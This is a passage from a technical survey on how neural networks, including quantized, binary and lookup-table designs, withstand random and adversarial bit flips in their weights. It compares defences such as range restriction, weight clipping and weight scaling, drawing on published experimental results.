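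An INT8 flip can do more damage by making a weight that hardly mattered as large as the largest weight in the layer. In another of elliothe's logs, for an 8-bit ResNet-18, a flip turned a −1 into 127 and lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 59.8%. A flip in a binary layer can't produce a weight larger than the ones already there.

How much storing weights in fewer bits helps depends on the gap between the average weight and the largest one. Take a layer with 100,000 weights that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Their average size is about 0.8σ, and the largest is about 4.4σ. Flipping a binary weight changes it by 1.6σ, whereas the worst single-bit flip in an INT8 weight changes it by 4.4σ, nearly three times as much.

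Bacellar and colleagues adapt their error formula for random flips to binary weights. When flips are rare, each binary weight contributes 4a², compared with (4/3)R² for an INT8 weight. In the bell-curve layer, this makes the expected squared error about ten times smaller at the same bit error rate, mostly because there are only an eighth as many bits that can flip. The average damage per flip is only about 20% lower than in INT8.

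In a radiation experiment that Breier and colleagues recount, a small digit recognizer with binary weights gave 39% fewer wrong outputs than its floating-point version, but a somewhat larger share of its errors changed the predicted digit.

### How many more flips does an attacker need?

In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (2020), He, Rakin and colleagues proposed binary weights as a defence. They trained networks with binary weights from the start, then attacked them with progressive bit search on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. To push accuracy below 11%, the attack needed 19.3 times as many flips on ResNet-20 as without the defence, and 480.1 times as many on VGG-11. An undefended 8-bit ResNet-20 takes about 28 flips, so the binary version takes roughly 540.

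These numbers have not held up well. *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from largely the same group, lists 89 flips for a ResNet-20 with binary weights. That is about three times the undefended figure, which is also closer to the gain the bell-curve estimate would suggest. Binary weights raised the count only from 34 to 48 for VGG-Small, a relative of VGG-11, but from 17 to 157 for ResNet-18.

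Flip counts vary widely between trained copies of the same network. In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) trained five 8-bit copies of ResNet-20 from different random starting points and attacked each copy five times. The average count was 7 for the weakest copy and 27.4 for the strongest. For VGG-11, the averages ranged from 42.6 to 113.2. An experimenter who trains one network with a defence and one without can therefore see a fourfold improvement by chance.

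Hector and colleagues also noticed that the 2020 paper gives two different averages, 56.6 and 16.4, for what should be the same undefended VGG-11. Using the higher average as the baseline instead of the lower one would divide any claimed improvement by about 3.5.

They found an even stranger case in the VGG-11 that He's group released for reproducing the attack, which took only 10 bit flips to break. Nearly all of its weights were close to zero, but each layer had one weight of magnitude near 3. Since the largest weight sets R, an attacker could change almost any weight in the layer to about that magnitude. Binary weights remove this weakness, but so would clipping the one outlying weight in each layer before quantizing, so binary weights shouldn't get credit for improving on a baseline that was unusually easy to break.

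Much of the flip count also comes after the classifier is already too inaccurate to use. One of the five ResNet-20 copies fell to 25% accuracy after 8 flips but took about 19 to reach 11%. Hector and colleagues recommend fixing the number of flips an attacker can make, or at least reporting several levels of damage.

Binary weights helped less against a stealthier attacker. In 2020, Rakin and colleagues tested targeted attacks that tried to make a network mistake one class for another without changing its other answers. They needed about five times as many bit flips when the weights were binary, but still succeeded more than 97% of the time, with a few tens of flips at most.

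### Binary activations and a wider network

RA-BNN, a 2021 design, makes the activations binary as well as the weights. Each neuron sums its weighted inputs and passes on only the sign of the result, so an error that changes the sum but not its sign does not affect the next layer.

Suppose a neuron has 1,152 inputs (a 3×3 filter reading 128 channels), every input and weight is +1 or −1, and the neuron outputs only the sign of the weighted sum. Flipping one weight changes the sum by exactly 2. If the terms are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely, the sum is typically about 34 away from zero, so a change of 2 alters the sign only about one time in 40. An ordinary neuron, which doesn't reduce its output to a sign, would usually pass on some error.

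Rakin and colleagues found that 89 bit flips reduced a ResNet-20 with binary weights to random guessing. When the activations were binary too, the attack needed 1,080 flips, but clean accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 92.7% for the 8-bit version. The rest of their method is designed to recover the lost accuracy.

More channels help a binary network recover accuracy, but widening every layer is expensive. A layer's weights connect its input channels to its output channels, so tripling both makes the network nine times as large. RA-BNN instead learns which layers need extra channels:

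1. Each output channel gets a trainable number m, which a mask turns into 0 or 1. A channel with mask 0 is disconnected, and the network grows when a channel's mask first switches to 1.
2. Training adjusts the weights and the masks together. A hard 0-or-1 choice has no useful gradient, so the method computes 1/(1 + exp(−(log s + g₀ − g₁)/T)), where s is a value between 0 and 1 that rises with m, g₀ and g₁ are random noise, and T controls how sharp the choice is. It rounds the result when running the network, but uses the smooth version to compute gradients.
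3. Once the network stops growing, the method discards the channels whose masks are 0 and trains the remaining network again without masks.

The only training goal throughout is accuracy on clean images, so any added resistance to faults is a side effect of the extra width.

Rakin and colleagues attacked each network three times, with a limit of 5,000 bit flips, and reported the attacker's best run. These are their results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-18. Sizes are in megabits, so a binary network's size equals its number of weights in millions.

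| Task | Design | Size | Clean accuracy | Flips | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 89.4 | 93.7% | 17 | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Binary weights | 11.2 | 93.7% | 157 | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Binary weights and activations | 11.2 | 91.1% | 666 | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | RA-BNN | 31.9 | 92.9% | 5,000 | 39.9% |
| ImageNet | 8-bit | 93.6 | 69.1% | 13 | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Binary weights and activations | 11.7 | 51.9% | 5,000 | 4.3% |
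| ImageNet | RA-BNN | 73.1 | 60.9% | 5,000 | 37.1% |

On ImageNet, the thousand-class photograph task, the fully binary version of RA-BNN still classified 37.1% of images correctly after 5,000 chosen flips, whereas 13 flips destroyed the 8-bit network's accuracy. The fully binary version's clean accuracy was 60.9%, a drop of 8.2 points, and it needed more than six times as many weights as the plain binary network, although it was still smaller than the 8-bit one. A variant that keeps its first and last layers in a wider format reached 62.9% clean accuracy.

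Widening a network doesn't always add much resistance. The widened RA-BNN version of ResNet-20 was seven times as large as the plain binary-weight version, and its clean accuracy recovered to 90.2%. Its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing after 1,150 bit flips, hardly more than the 1,080 needed for the unwidened network with binary activations. In this case, the extra memory improved accuracy, but nearly all the protection came from the binary activations.

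Targeted attacks did more damage to RA-BNN than untargeted ones. When the attacker tried to send every input to one class, 4,230 bit flips reduced the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to 11.0% accuracy, whereas 5,000 untargeted flips had left it at 39.9%. VGG-Small kept 70.5% accuracy after 5,000 targeted flips, compared with 80.4% after untargeted ones. Sending every input to one class is the crudest kind of targeted attack, and Rakin and colleagues did not repeat the stealthy one-class attack that had worked against binary weights in 2020.

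### Are those flip counts real?

Rakin and colleagues say that RA-BNN completely defeats the bit-flip attack. They chose the limit of 5,000 flips because an earlier Rowhammer attack on well-protected memory took 95 hours to flip 91 bits, and at that speed 5,000 flips would take about seven months. The limit is reasonable for that attacker, but it is a poor guide to what someone holding the device could do, since one pulse in Breier's experiment changed about two million bits. An attacker can't choose which bits the pulse changes, but RA-BNN's evaluation doesn't include random corruption on that scale.

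A bigger worry is that the search itself may work badly on binary networks. Progressive bit search ranks the bits in each layer by gradient, but the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its true gradient is useless. RA-BNN trains with a smooth substitute whose gradient is zero wherever the input z satisfies |z| > √2/t. During training, t rises from 0.01 to 10, so by the end every activation further than about 0.14 from zero has a gradient of exactly zero. If the attacker computes gradients through the same function, many bits will look harmless no matter what flipping them would do. Some of the 1,080 flips may therefore have been needed only because the search chose bits poorly. An attack that doesn't rely on those gradients would test this, but Rakin and colleagues don't report one.

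*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, by another group, describes a different attack that needs no training data or step-by-step search. The paper lists binarization among the defences the attack gets around.

Most binary networks keep their first and last layers in a wider format, where one sign flip can do more damage. RA-BNN makes those layers binary too, so it may hold up better. However, a binary network's flip count is hard to trust when it comes from progressive bit search alone.

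The same paper also shows why random tests can be falsely reassuring. In many of the 48 ordinary image classifiers it covers, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently lower accuracy, because only a few signs have a large effect. Giving all the weights in a layer the same magnitude removes one reason for that imbalance, but some weights still matter more because of their position in the network.

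### Binary and ternary language models

All of these binary networks classify small images or photographs. Developers have also built language models with ternary weights, each −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale. These would be the obvious place to try the idea on a modern system, but a search of preprints since 2025 found no test of a binary or ternary language model under bit flips.

The results on image models may not carry over to language models. Binary weights limit how much a bit flip can change a weight, but a language model's activation outliers would still multiply that change. RA-BNN avoids this by making activations binary too, which ternary language models generally don't do. Ternary weights can also be stored in a way that lets a single flip change several of them. Five ternary weights have 3^5 = 243 possible combinations, so they can be packed into one byte, and flipping one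 bit of that byte can alter more than one weight.

### Replacing neurons with lookup tables

Bacellar and colleagues go further and remove the weights altogether. Their preferred design, the differentiable weightless network, consists of small tables of bits.

A table with K binary inputs has 2^K entries, one for each combination of inputs. A table with three inputs therefore has eight entries. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, they form the binary number 101, so the table outputs the bit in position 5. The lookup uses no multiplication or addition. The table can represent any yes-or-no function of its inputs, and training fills in the entries.

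A whole network works like this:

1. It converts the input, such as a picture, into a list of bits.
2. Each table in the first layer reads K of those bits, which a fixed random wiring selects, and outputs one bit.
3. The tables in the next layer read those outputs in the same way.
4. Each class has its own group of tables in the last layer. The network counts the 1s in each group and picks the class with the most.

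Table entries are bits, so they don't have ordinary gradients either. During training, the method instead uses an estimate of how the loss would change if a given entry flipped.

A flipped entry matters only when the inputs select it. In a table with six inputs, that is one combination out of 64, so the table would give the wrong output about 1.6% of the time if all combinations were equally common. In practice some combinations occur more often than others, and an attacker would prefer an entry that the network reads often.

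For a single flip, this is only slightly better than the binary neuron above, where one flip altered the output for about one input in 40. The table's advantage is clearer when many bits flip. Each lookup reads a single stored bit, so at a bit error rate p, a table with correct inputs gives a wrong output with probability p. A binary neuron uses all of its weights every time, so every flip adds to the error. With many weights and inputs set by fair coin tosses, its sign is wrong with probability arccos(1 − 2p)/π. At a bit error rate of 0.1%, the neuron is wrong 2.0% of the time and the table 0.1%. At 1%, the figures are 6.4% and 1%.

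The vote at the end helps too. Suppose a class has N tables in the last layer, and s of them output 1. If each output is wrong with probability p, the expected count becomes

s(1 − p) + (N − s)p = s(1 − 2p) + pN

Every class with N tables gets the same extra pN, so the expected gap between two classes is multiplied by 1 − 2p and keeps its sign as long as p is below 50%. With 20% of the outputs wrong, the gap is still 60% of its original size. With enough tables to average out the noise, the right class usually wins. Deeper networks are more complicated, because a wrong output in one layer makes the next layer read the wrong entry.

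### What the experiments found

Bacellar and colleagues tested these networks on tasks they group under MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for very small devices. The tasks were recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and spoken keywords, and detecting faulty machines by sound. They flipped each parameter bit independently with probability p, and ran about 100 trials for each value of p.

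The first experiment compared number formats in small networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. Accuracy collapsed in the FP32 and FP16 networks at an error rate of around 0.001%, while networks with binary weights remained usable up to an error rate of about 0.1%. At that higher rate, the floating-point networks lost roughly 62 percentage points of accuracy on average, and the lookup-table networks lost almost no accuracy.

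They then tested much higher error rates, using the benchmark's standard convolutional networks for comparison. The floating-point versions fell to chance accuracy at 1%, the lowest rate in this test, and the binary version did so at a slightly higher rate. At 10%, the standard networks were about 65 points below their clean accuracy, while the lookup-table networks had lost 2 points. The lookup-table networks had lost 8 points at 20% and fell to chance only at 50%, where a stored bit carries no information about its original value.

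These are by far the best results for random flips in this group of designs, but they don't isolate the effect of the tables because the compared networks also differ in depth, wiring and activation functions. Bacellar and colleagues accept that lookup tables may slightly reduce clean accuracy, and in keyword spotting, FP32 started with slightly higher accuracy than the binary network but collapsed much earlier.

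### Recovery when every bit is wrong

At error rates above 50%, networks with two, four or six layers of tables start to recover, substantially so as the rate approaches 100%, while networks with an odd number of layers tend to give inverted outputs.

This is because two inversions can cancel. If every stored bit has flipped but the network's input is correct, the tables in the first layer output the opposite of what they should. A second-layer table that should receive inputs x and output T[x] instead receives x̄, which is x with every bit inverted. Because the table's own entries are also inverted, it outputs the opposite of T[x̄], which equals T[x] whenever T[x̄] and T[x] differ.

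For some tables, inverting all the inputs inverts the output. This is true of a table that outputs the majority of three inputs, but not of one that checks whether two inputs differ, because inverting both inputs doesn't change whether they differ. Let α be the share of inputs x for which a table gives opposite outputs on x and its inverse x̄. Bacellar and colleagues prove that when both the table's inputs and its entries are inverted, it recovers its correct output with probability α.

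Recovery becomes less likely with depth because each pair of layers has to cancel. If each pair succeeds with probability 0.9 and the pairs are independent, a two-layer network recovers 90% of the time, and a six-layer network, which has three pairs, recovers about 73% of the time.

This is close to useless as a defence, since an attacker gains nothing by flipping every bit when flipping half of them would be enough. But it confirms that errors travel through these networks very differently than through a weighted sum.

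### How far lookup tables can go

The main obstacle to using lookup tables in a large model is their size. Each extra input doubles the table, so six inputs need 64 entries and 20 inputs need about a million. A neuron in a language model often has thousands of inputs, too many for any table. Designers have to use many small tables with few connections instead, which means finding a new architecture and training it from scratch. Researchers have combined lookup tables with ordinary weights inside vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind language models to images. But Bacellar and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that tables alone can replace a large convolutional network or transformer.

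The evidence that lookup tables resist attacks is also weaker than the random-flip results suggest. Bacellar and colleagues mention bit-flip attacks as one possible cause of very high error rates, but they tested only independent random flips. An attacker would look for entries that the network reads often, in tables whose outputs feed many others. Each flip would still change only one bit of its table's output at a time, so the attack might need a great many flips. Nobody has yet run that search, so lookup tables have no flip count to compare with the 13 flips for an 8-bit ResNet-18 or the 1,080 for a binary ResNet-20.

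## Does limiting the range of values stop an error from spreading?

A flipped exponent bit can ruin a network's output by sending a huge value through its layers. Range restriction reduces that value before later layers can multiply it further, but leaves the corrupted weight in place. Its simplest form needs no retraining, so an operator can add it to a trained network.

### How range restriction works

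Most image networks use an activation function called ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into 0 and passes positive ones unchanged. It has no upper limit. If a corrupted weight makes x a million, the next layer receives a million. Range restriction adds a limit in three steps:

1. Run the intact network on ordinary inputs and record the largest activation in each layer.
2. Replace ReLU with a version that has an upper bound T, usually the recorded maximum or somewhat less.
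3. Whenever an activation exceeds T, set it either to T or to 0.

Suppose a layer's bound is 10 and a fault adds 1,024 to one activation. In the last row, an unusual input pushes an activation past the bound without a fault.

| Correct value | Computed value | Set to the bound | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,026 | 10 (off by 8) | 0 (off by 2) |
| 9 | 1,033 | 10 (off by 1) | 0 (off by 9) |
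| 11 | 11 | 10 (off by 1) | 0 (off by 11) |

When a fault pushes a value out of range, replacing it with zero leaves a smaller error than replacing it with the bound if the correct value was below half the bound. Most ReLU activations are that low, and many are exactly 0. The bound is the safer replacement when a large value is genuine and not the result of a fault.

Whether out-of-range values are set to the limit of 10 or to 0 matters more when one fault affects many activations. A corrupted convolution weight can push a whole map of outputs out of range. If they are all set to 10, the next layer receives the input it would get if a feature were present at maximum strength everywhere in the image, while setting them to 0 represents the feature as absent.

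### From one bound per layer to one per neuron

*FT-ClipAct* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2019) sets out-of-range values to zero and tunes the threshold for each layer. It scores a threshold by simulating random bit flips at several error rates and measuring the area under the curve of accuracy against error rate. The best threshold was always below the recorded maximum, but the score dropped sharply once the threshold was low enough to remove values the network needed. The search splits the interval from 0 to the maximum into three equal parts, tests the four edges, keeps the region around the best edge and repeats.

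In one experiment, researchers flipped random bits in the stored weights of two CIFAR-10 classifiers. One of them, AlexNet, had an accuracy of 72.8% without errors. At a bit error rate of 5 in 10 million, its accuracy averaged 69.36% with clipping and 51.16% without. Clipping improved the worst cases even more. At a rate of 5 in 100 million, accuracy fell as low as 13.66% without clipping, but stayed close to the error-free level in every trial with it.

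*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, which sets out-of-range values to the bound instead. Ranger uses each layer's maximum over 20% of the training data as the bound. It also covers some steps that follow the activation function, such as max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. In the paper's example, two successive activation functions have bounds of 10 and 1,000, and a fault in the pooling step between them turns a 2 into 1,026. If only the activation functions have bounds, the second one reduces the faulty value to 1,000. Ranger also applies the first bound to the pooling step, which reduces the value to 10.

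Chen and colleagues instead assumed that memory was protected and flipped one bit per run in a value the network had just computed. Limiting the range of values cut the share of faults that changed the prediction from 14.92% to 0.44% in six classifiers, without reducing accuracy on fault-free runs. In two networks that steer cars, it cut the share of harmful faults from 23.76% to 2.49%.

Tighter bounds give more protection but can reduce accuracy. In a retrained version of one steering network, Chen and colleagues lowered the bounds from the maximum to the 99.9th percentile. The share of faults that swung the steering by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%. Without faults, the average steering error rose only from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, but the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, rose by 41%.

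Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *FitAct*, noticed that neurons in the same layer have very different maximums, so a bound that suits the busiest neuron is far too loose for a quiet one. They gave each neuron i its own bound λ_i. A hard cutoff has no useful gradient with respect to the bound, so they trained a smooth version. With a positive steepness k, it amounts to

f(x) = max(0, x / (1 + e^(k(x − λ_i))))

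This function is almost the same as ReLU for inputs well below the neuron's bound λ_i, and its output returns to 0 well above the bound. Training starts each bound at the neuron's recorded maximum, keeps the weights fixed, and adds a penalty proportional to the average of λ_i², which lowers the bounds until accuracy starts to suffer.

At a bit error rate of 3 in a million, FitAct kept a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 at 90.28% accuracy and a ResNet-50 at 84.81%. FT-ClipAct kept them at 61.63% and 52.47%, and Ranger gave almost no protection. The FitAct paper describes FT-ClipAct's threshold as the layer's maximum and doesn't mention the tuning step, so it may have tested a weaker version than the original.

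| Design | Bound | Out-of-range values become | Added computation | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-ClipAct | One per layer, tuned | 0 | Not measured | One number per layer |
| Ranger | One per layer, the maximum | The bound | 0.53% more arithmetic | Negligible |
| FitAct | One per neuron, trained | 0 | 4.5–11.1% more time | 0.6–5.4% |

The faults in this test were very different from those in Ranger's own tests, where it did better. A ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million parameters, so at 32 bits each, an error rate of 3 in a million means more than 2,000 corrupted bits, while Chen and colleagues never flipped more than five. Ghavami and colleagues blame Ranger's failure on the bound, a large positive number that continues through the network.

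Chen and colleagues rejected zeroing because it gave wrong answers on three of five images, but that is a very small sample. The other two teams kept accuracy high with zeroing on whole test sets, so the evidence favours zeroing for flips in stored weights.

### Transformers

In a convolutional network, each output depends on a small patch of the previous layer, which helps contain an error. In a transformer, attention lets every position draw on every other. *Global Clipper* (2024) describes ordinary range restriction as less effective in transformers, and adds bounds to the linear layers inside the attention blocks of object detectors such as DINO-DETR. Like Ranger, it computes the bounds from 20% of the training data.

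Bounds in those places have a further use in language models, which cache intermediate results from the prompt and reuse them for every later token. Huang and colleagues found that faults that occur while the model processes the prompt mainly corrupt this cache. Bounding the layers that fill it could therefore keep one huge value from affecting the whole answer. Arithmetic faults are especially harmful while the model produces its first token, so a bound would need to be active from the start.

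Activation outliers make the bound hard to choose. A single bound for Liu and Chen's OPT-125M layer would have to allow the outlier at 6, so an ordinary channel could grow to 30 times its normal size without exceeding the bound. Separate bounds for each channel, similar to FitAct's, would be much tighter. Zeroing is also riskier here than in image networks. If an unusual prompt pushed a genuine outlier past its bound, zeroing would remove a value the model may depend on, as Llama 2 does.

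### Limiting the weights

A designer can also limit the weights. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) clips every weight to between −w_max and w_max after each training update. Its main network, which classified CIFAR-10 images, had 5.5 million 8-bit weights, so a bit error rate of 1% flips about 440,000 bits.

| Largest allowed weight | Normalization | Clean error | Error with 1% of bits flipped |
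|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Group | 4.32% | 32.05% |
| 0.15 | Group | 4.42% | 13.08% |
| 0.1 | Group | 4.82% | 8.93% |
| 0.1 | Batch | 4.46% | 18.32% |
| 0.05 | Group | 5.44% | 7.18% |
| 0.025 | Group | 7.10% | 8.18% |

Stutz and colleagues show that limiting the range of weights doesn't help simply by making errors smaller. Halving every weight in a layer halves the error from a bit flip, but it also halves the signal, and the network's decision usually doesn't depend on the overall scale. The expected-error formula gives the absolute error, so a smaller R helps only if the signal doesn't shrink with it.

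The researchers attribute the clipped network's resistance to redundancy. Training rewards confident answers, which require large differences between the final scores. If no weight can be large, the network has to add up many moderate ones, so each flip disturbs a smaller share of the total. To test this, the researchers trained a clipped network to aim for only 90% confidence, which reduced the pressure to build up large scores. Its error under flips rose from 13.08% to 29.40%, almost back to the unclipped level. This is good evidence for redundancy because both clipped networks had the same limit on their weights.

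The type of normalization also matters. Group normalization computes the mean and spread of the activations for each image, while batch normalization normally uses averages stored during training. With the same weight limit, switching from group to batch normalization doubled the error under bit flips, although clean error fell slightly. A likely reason is that thousands of corrupted weights shift the activations away from the stored averages, so batch normalization corrects for the wrong distribution. Group normalization might not have this advantage against a single enormous error, which would skew the computed mean and spread and shrink all the other activations.

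Stutz and colleagues also tested adversarially chosen bit flips. Their attack uses gradients to change many weights at once, flipping at most one bit in each, and they found it more effective than progressive bit search. Up to 320 flips pushed an ordinary network's error above 90%, the level of random guessing. Combining weight clipping with training on adversarial flips kept the error to 26.22%, and clipping alone was also a strong baseline. Rakin and colleagues had concluded in 2019 that training on flips didn't help, so either the stronger attack or the clipping seems to explain the different result.

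### Storing a transformed weight

Two methods change the stored number and convert it back when the network reads it. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, multiply each layer's weights by a constant c before storing them and divide by c afterwards. If a flip changes the stored number by e, the recovered weight is

(cW − e) / c = W − e/c

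The weights in a layer are multiplied by c = t / max|W|, where t is just below 2, so that the weight with the largest magnitude almost fills the available range.

In an 8-bit fixed-point format that runs from −2 to 1.98, flipping the top bit changes the stored number by 2. If the layer's largest weight is 0.5, then c is about 4 and the weight changes by only 0.5. An ordinary INT8 network with a separate scale for each layer gets the same benefit. Stutz and colleagues found that flipping 0.05% of the bits gave an error of 86.01% with one range for the whole network and 5.51% with one range per layer.

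In floating point, the method works only if the top exponent bit is safe from faults, which Fuengfusin and Tamukoh assume. While that bit is 0, an FP32 or FP16 number stays below 2 whatever happens to the other bits. After the division by c, a corrupted weight therefore stays below 2/c, roughly the layer's largest uncorrupted weight. For example, one flip in a lower exponent bit can change an unscaled weight of 0.05 to 0.8. With c = 4, the weight is stored as 0.2, and one flip can still change it to 0.8, but dividing by 4 brings it down to 0.2.

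With one bit in 1,000 flipped, a larger scale raised the accuracy of an FP32 ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 4.83% to 53.78%. But the comparison network is labelled t = 1.0, which by the formula means its largest weight was already scaled to 1, so the gain over an unscaled network is unclear. The assumption about the top exponent bit also removes the most dangerous flip from the test. That assumption is plausible, because only two weights in the four networks examined were outside the range from −2 to 2, and the hardware could force the bit to 0 for all the others.

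Dividing every weight takes time, but because ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for positive c, the network can carry the constants through its layers and divide only its final scores. This shortcut reduced AlexNet's clean accuracy from 56.55% to 54.13%, and it doesn't work with strongly curved activation functions such as tanh.

The second method, in Fuengfusin and Tamukoh's *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (2024), stores a number v and uses tanh(v) as the weight. Tanh is nearly a straight line close to zero but flattens out at −1 and 1. If a bit flip turns a stored 0.05 into 1.7 × 10^37, the network uses a weight of 1. Tanh also shrinks errors among large stored values. A change from 2 to 3 moves the weight only from 0.964 to 0.995. If the stored value became "not a number", the weight would too, because tanh of that value is undefined.

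The network has to learn weights that suit the curve, but five rounds of fine-tuning were enough for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy in FP32 rose slightly, from 69.76% to 70.33%. At a bit error rate of 1 in 100,000, it kept 67.26%, while the ordinary version fell to 0.10%. That rate flips the top exponent bit in about 120 of its nearly 12 million weights, and the network evidently tolerates 120 weights of size 1. It lost more than half its accuracy at ten times that rate. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh tested both methods only on random flips.

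### When the wrong value is inside the range

Most of the evidence for clipping activations comes from number formats that can represent very large values. Even the fixed-point formats in these studies have a wide range. Ghavami and colleagues used 15 bits for the whole-number part of each parameter, so flipping the sign bit changes a weight by 32,768. Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work with 8-bit quantization too, but didn't test it.

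Ma and Bloom (2026) tested two ways of limiting the range of values, ordinary clipping and Ranger, in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*. They trained small INT8 networks on six tasks that predict a number, such as a house price, and flipped random bursts of neighbouring bits in the weights and biases. Averaged over the six tasks, the faults added 0.98 times as much error with clipping as they did in an unprotected network, and 0.99 times as much with Ranger, so neither method helped much. The bounds matched the range that the quantized numbers could already represent, which left almost nothing to clip.

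Ma and Bloom wrote their own versions of both defences to compare with their repair method. Their networks had at most about 70,000 parameters, and small errors matter more when predicting a number than when picking a class. A large INT8 classifier might benefit more. But the explanation doesn't depend on these details. Even on the outlier channel, the INT8 flip in the OPT-125M example changed the output by only 7.7. If the outputs normally reach 10, a bound of 10 would usually miss that error.

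Range restriction may still be useful in a quantized network because of the high-precision tensors, which Ma and Bloom either quantized or left out of the attack. A flip in a 32-bit bias can produce a huge value in one channel, which a bound would contain. A flip in a scale shared by the whole layer is worse because it can push most of the layer's outputs past the bound. Clipping them all to the same number, or to zero, would destroy the information they carried. The bounds need protection too, because an attacker who lowered a layer's only bound to almost zero could suppress the layer's outputs.

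An attacker can also deliberately choose bit flips that keep values within the limits. Guo and colleagues ruined BF16 language models with in-range flips, and clipping weights at the layer's maximum would not stop any of them. An upper bound also can't prevent damage caused by removing a value, such as Llama-7B's critical weight.

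## Do larger or differently connected networks survive more faults?

Clipping keeps a wrong value small, but that value still enters the sum. The network might still produce the right answer if enough intact neurons outweigh the faulty one. Most networks have many more neurons than their task needs, so a designer could hope to gain protection by building a bigger network or connecting it differently.

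### How many neurons a network can lose

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, treated a network as a distributed system whose parts can break down one by one. They begin with a single hidden layer. Each neuron i outputs a value y_i between 0 and 1, and the network's output is the weighted sum Σ w_i y_i. Three quantities matter:

- ε is the largest output error that the user will accept.
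- ε′ is the largest error that the intact network makes, which is smaller than ε.
- w_m is the size of the largest output weight.

A crashed neuron sends 0 instead of y_i, which changes the output by at most w_m. The error therefore stays within ε for every input, whichever neurons crash, as long as

N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_m

Suppose the user accepts an error of 0.10, the intact network is off by at most 0.04, and no output weight exceeds 0.01. Then any six neurons can crash without pushing the error past 0.10. If just one weight is 0.07, the guarantee drops to zero crashes, because the neuron behind that weight could be the one that crashes. The total number of neurons doesn't appear in the formula.

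Spare neurons help only if they make the individual weights smaller. Replacing each hidden neuron with ten copies and dividing the output weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. The largest output weight falls from 0.01 to 0.001, so the network can lose 60 neurons instead of six. But it also has ten times as many neurons, so the share it can lose is the same. Adding neurons this way therefore protects against a fixed number of faults but not against a fixed fault rate.

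A bit flip usually makes a neuron send a wrong value instead of silencing it. For L layers and arbitrary wrong values, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that the network stays within ε if

C · Σ_l f_l · K^(L−l) · w^(L+1) · Π_(l′>l) (N_l′ − f_l′) · w^(l′) < ε − ε′

Here f_l of the N_l neurons in layer l are faulty, and the product runs over the later layers up to L. The largest weight entering layer l is w^(l), and w^(L+1) is the largest output weight. K is the steepest slope of the activation function, and C is the largest value that a faulty neuron can send. (A neuron that should send 1 but sends −C is off by C + 1, so it's safer to read C as the largest error in a neuron's output.)

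An example network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, with C = 1 and K = 1/4. Its largest weight into the second layer is 0.2, and its largest output weight is 0.01. A faulty neuron in the second layer can move the output by up to 0.01. A faulty neuron in the first layer affects all 100 neurons in the second, so it can move the output by up to 1/4 × 100 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.05. With a margin of 0.06, the network can tolerate five faulty neurons in the second layer or one in the first. Doubling the width of the second layer without shrinking its weights raises the maximum effect of a first-layer fault from 0.05 to 0.10, so the network is no longer guaranteed to survive even one such fault.

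Range restriction is needed before size can help, because C multiplies everything else in the bound. If C has no limit, as with ordinary ReLU, no network, however large, can tolerate a single faulty neuron.

This is a worst-case result, so it fits an attacker who chooses the fault but overestimates the damage from accidental ones. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, extended it to average damage because testing every combination of failures is infeasible, since a chip with 150 neurons can lose 50 of them in about 2 × 10^40 ways. In their experiments too, the most robust networks had low, evenly distributed weights.

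### Wider layers and bigger models

In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues measured how a network's width affects its vulnerability to bit flips. They counted or estimated the vulnerable parameters in 19 FP32 image classifiers, calling a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits made the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy.

| Task | Width | Parameters | Vulnerable | Share |
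|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 21,840 | 10,972 | 50.2% |
| MNIST | Double | 85,670 | 42,812 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half | 197,726 | 92,058 | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 776,394 | 363,630 | 46.8% |

Doubling the width roughly quadrupled the number of vulnerable parameters but left their share almost unchanged. In five well-known ImageNet architectures, between 41% and 49% of the parameters were vulnerable. Inception-v3 had the lowest share, but it stores some parameters that it uses only in training. Without them, its share was 46.5%.

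Hong and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, alone and with batch normalization. The share of vulnerable parameters fell by at most 6.3 percentage points, and it rose in two of the networks with batch normalization. Dropout trains a network to tolerate neurons that output 0, but a flipped exponent bit makes a neuron output an enormous number.

Changing the activation function had a much larger effect. With ReLU, only about half the parameters were vulnerable, because ReLU turns huge negative values into 0, so corrupting a negative weight usually does no harm. With PReLU, which lets negative values through, 99% were vulnerable. With ReLU6, which caps activations at 6, the share of vulnerable parameters in AlexNet fell from 47% to 3%.

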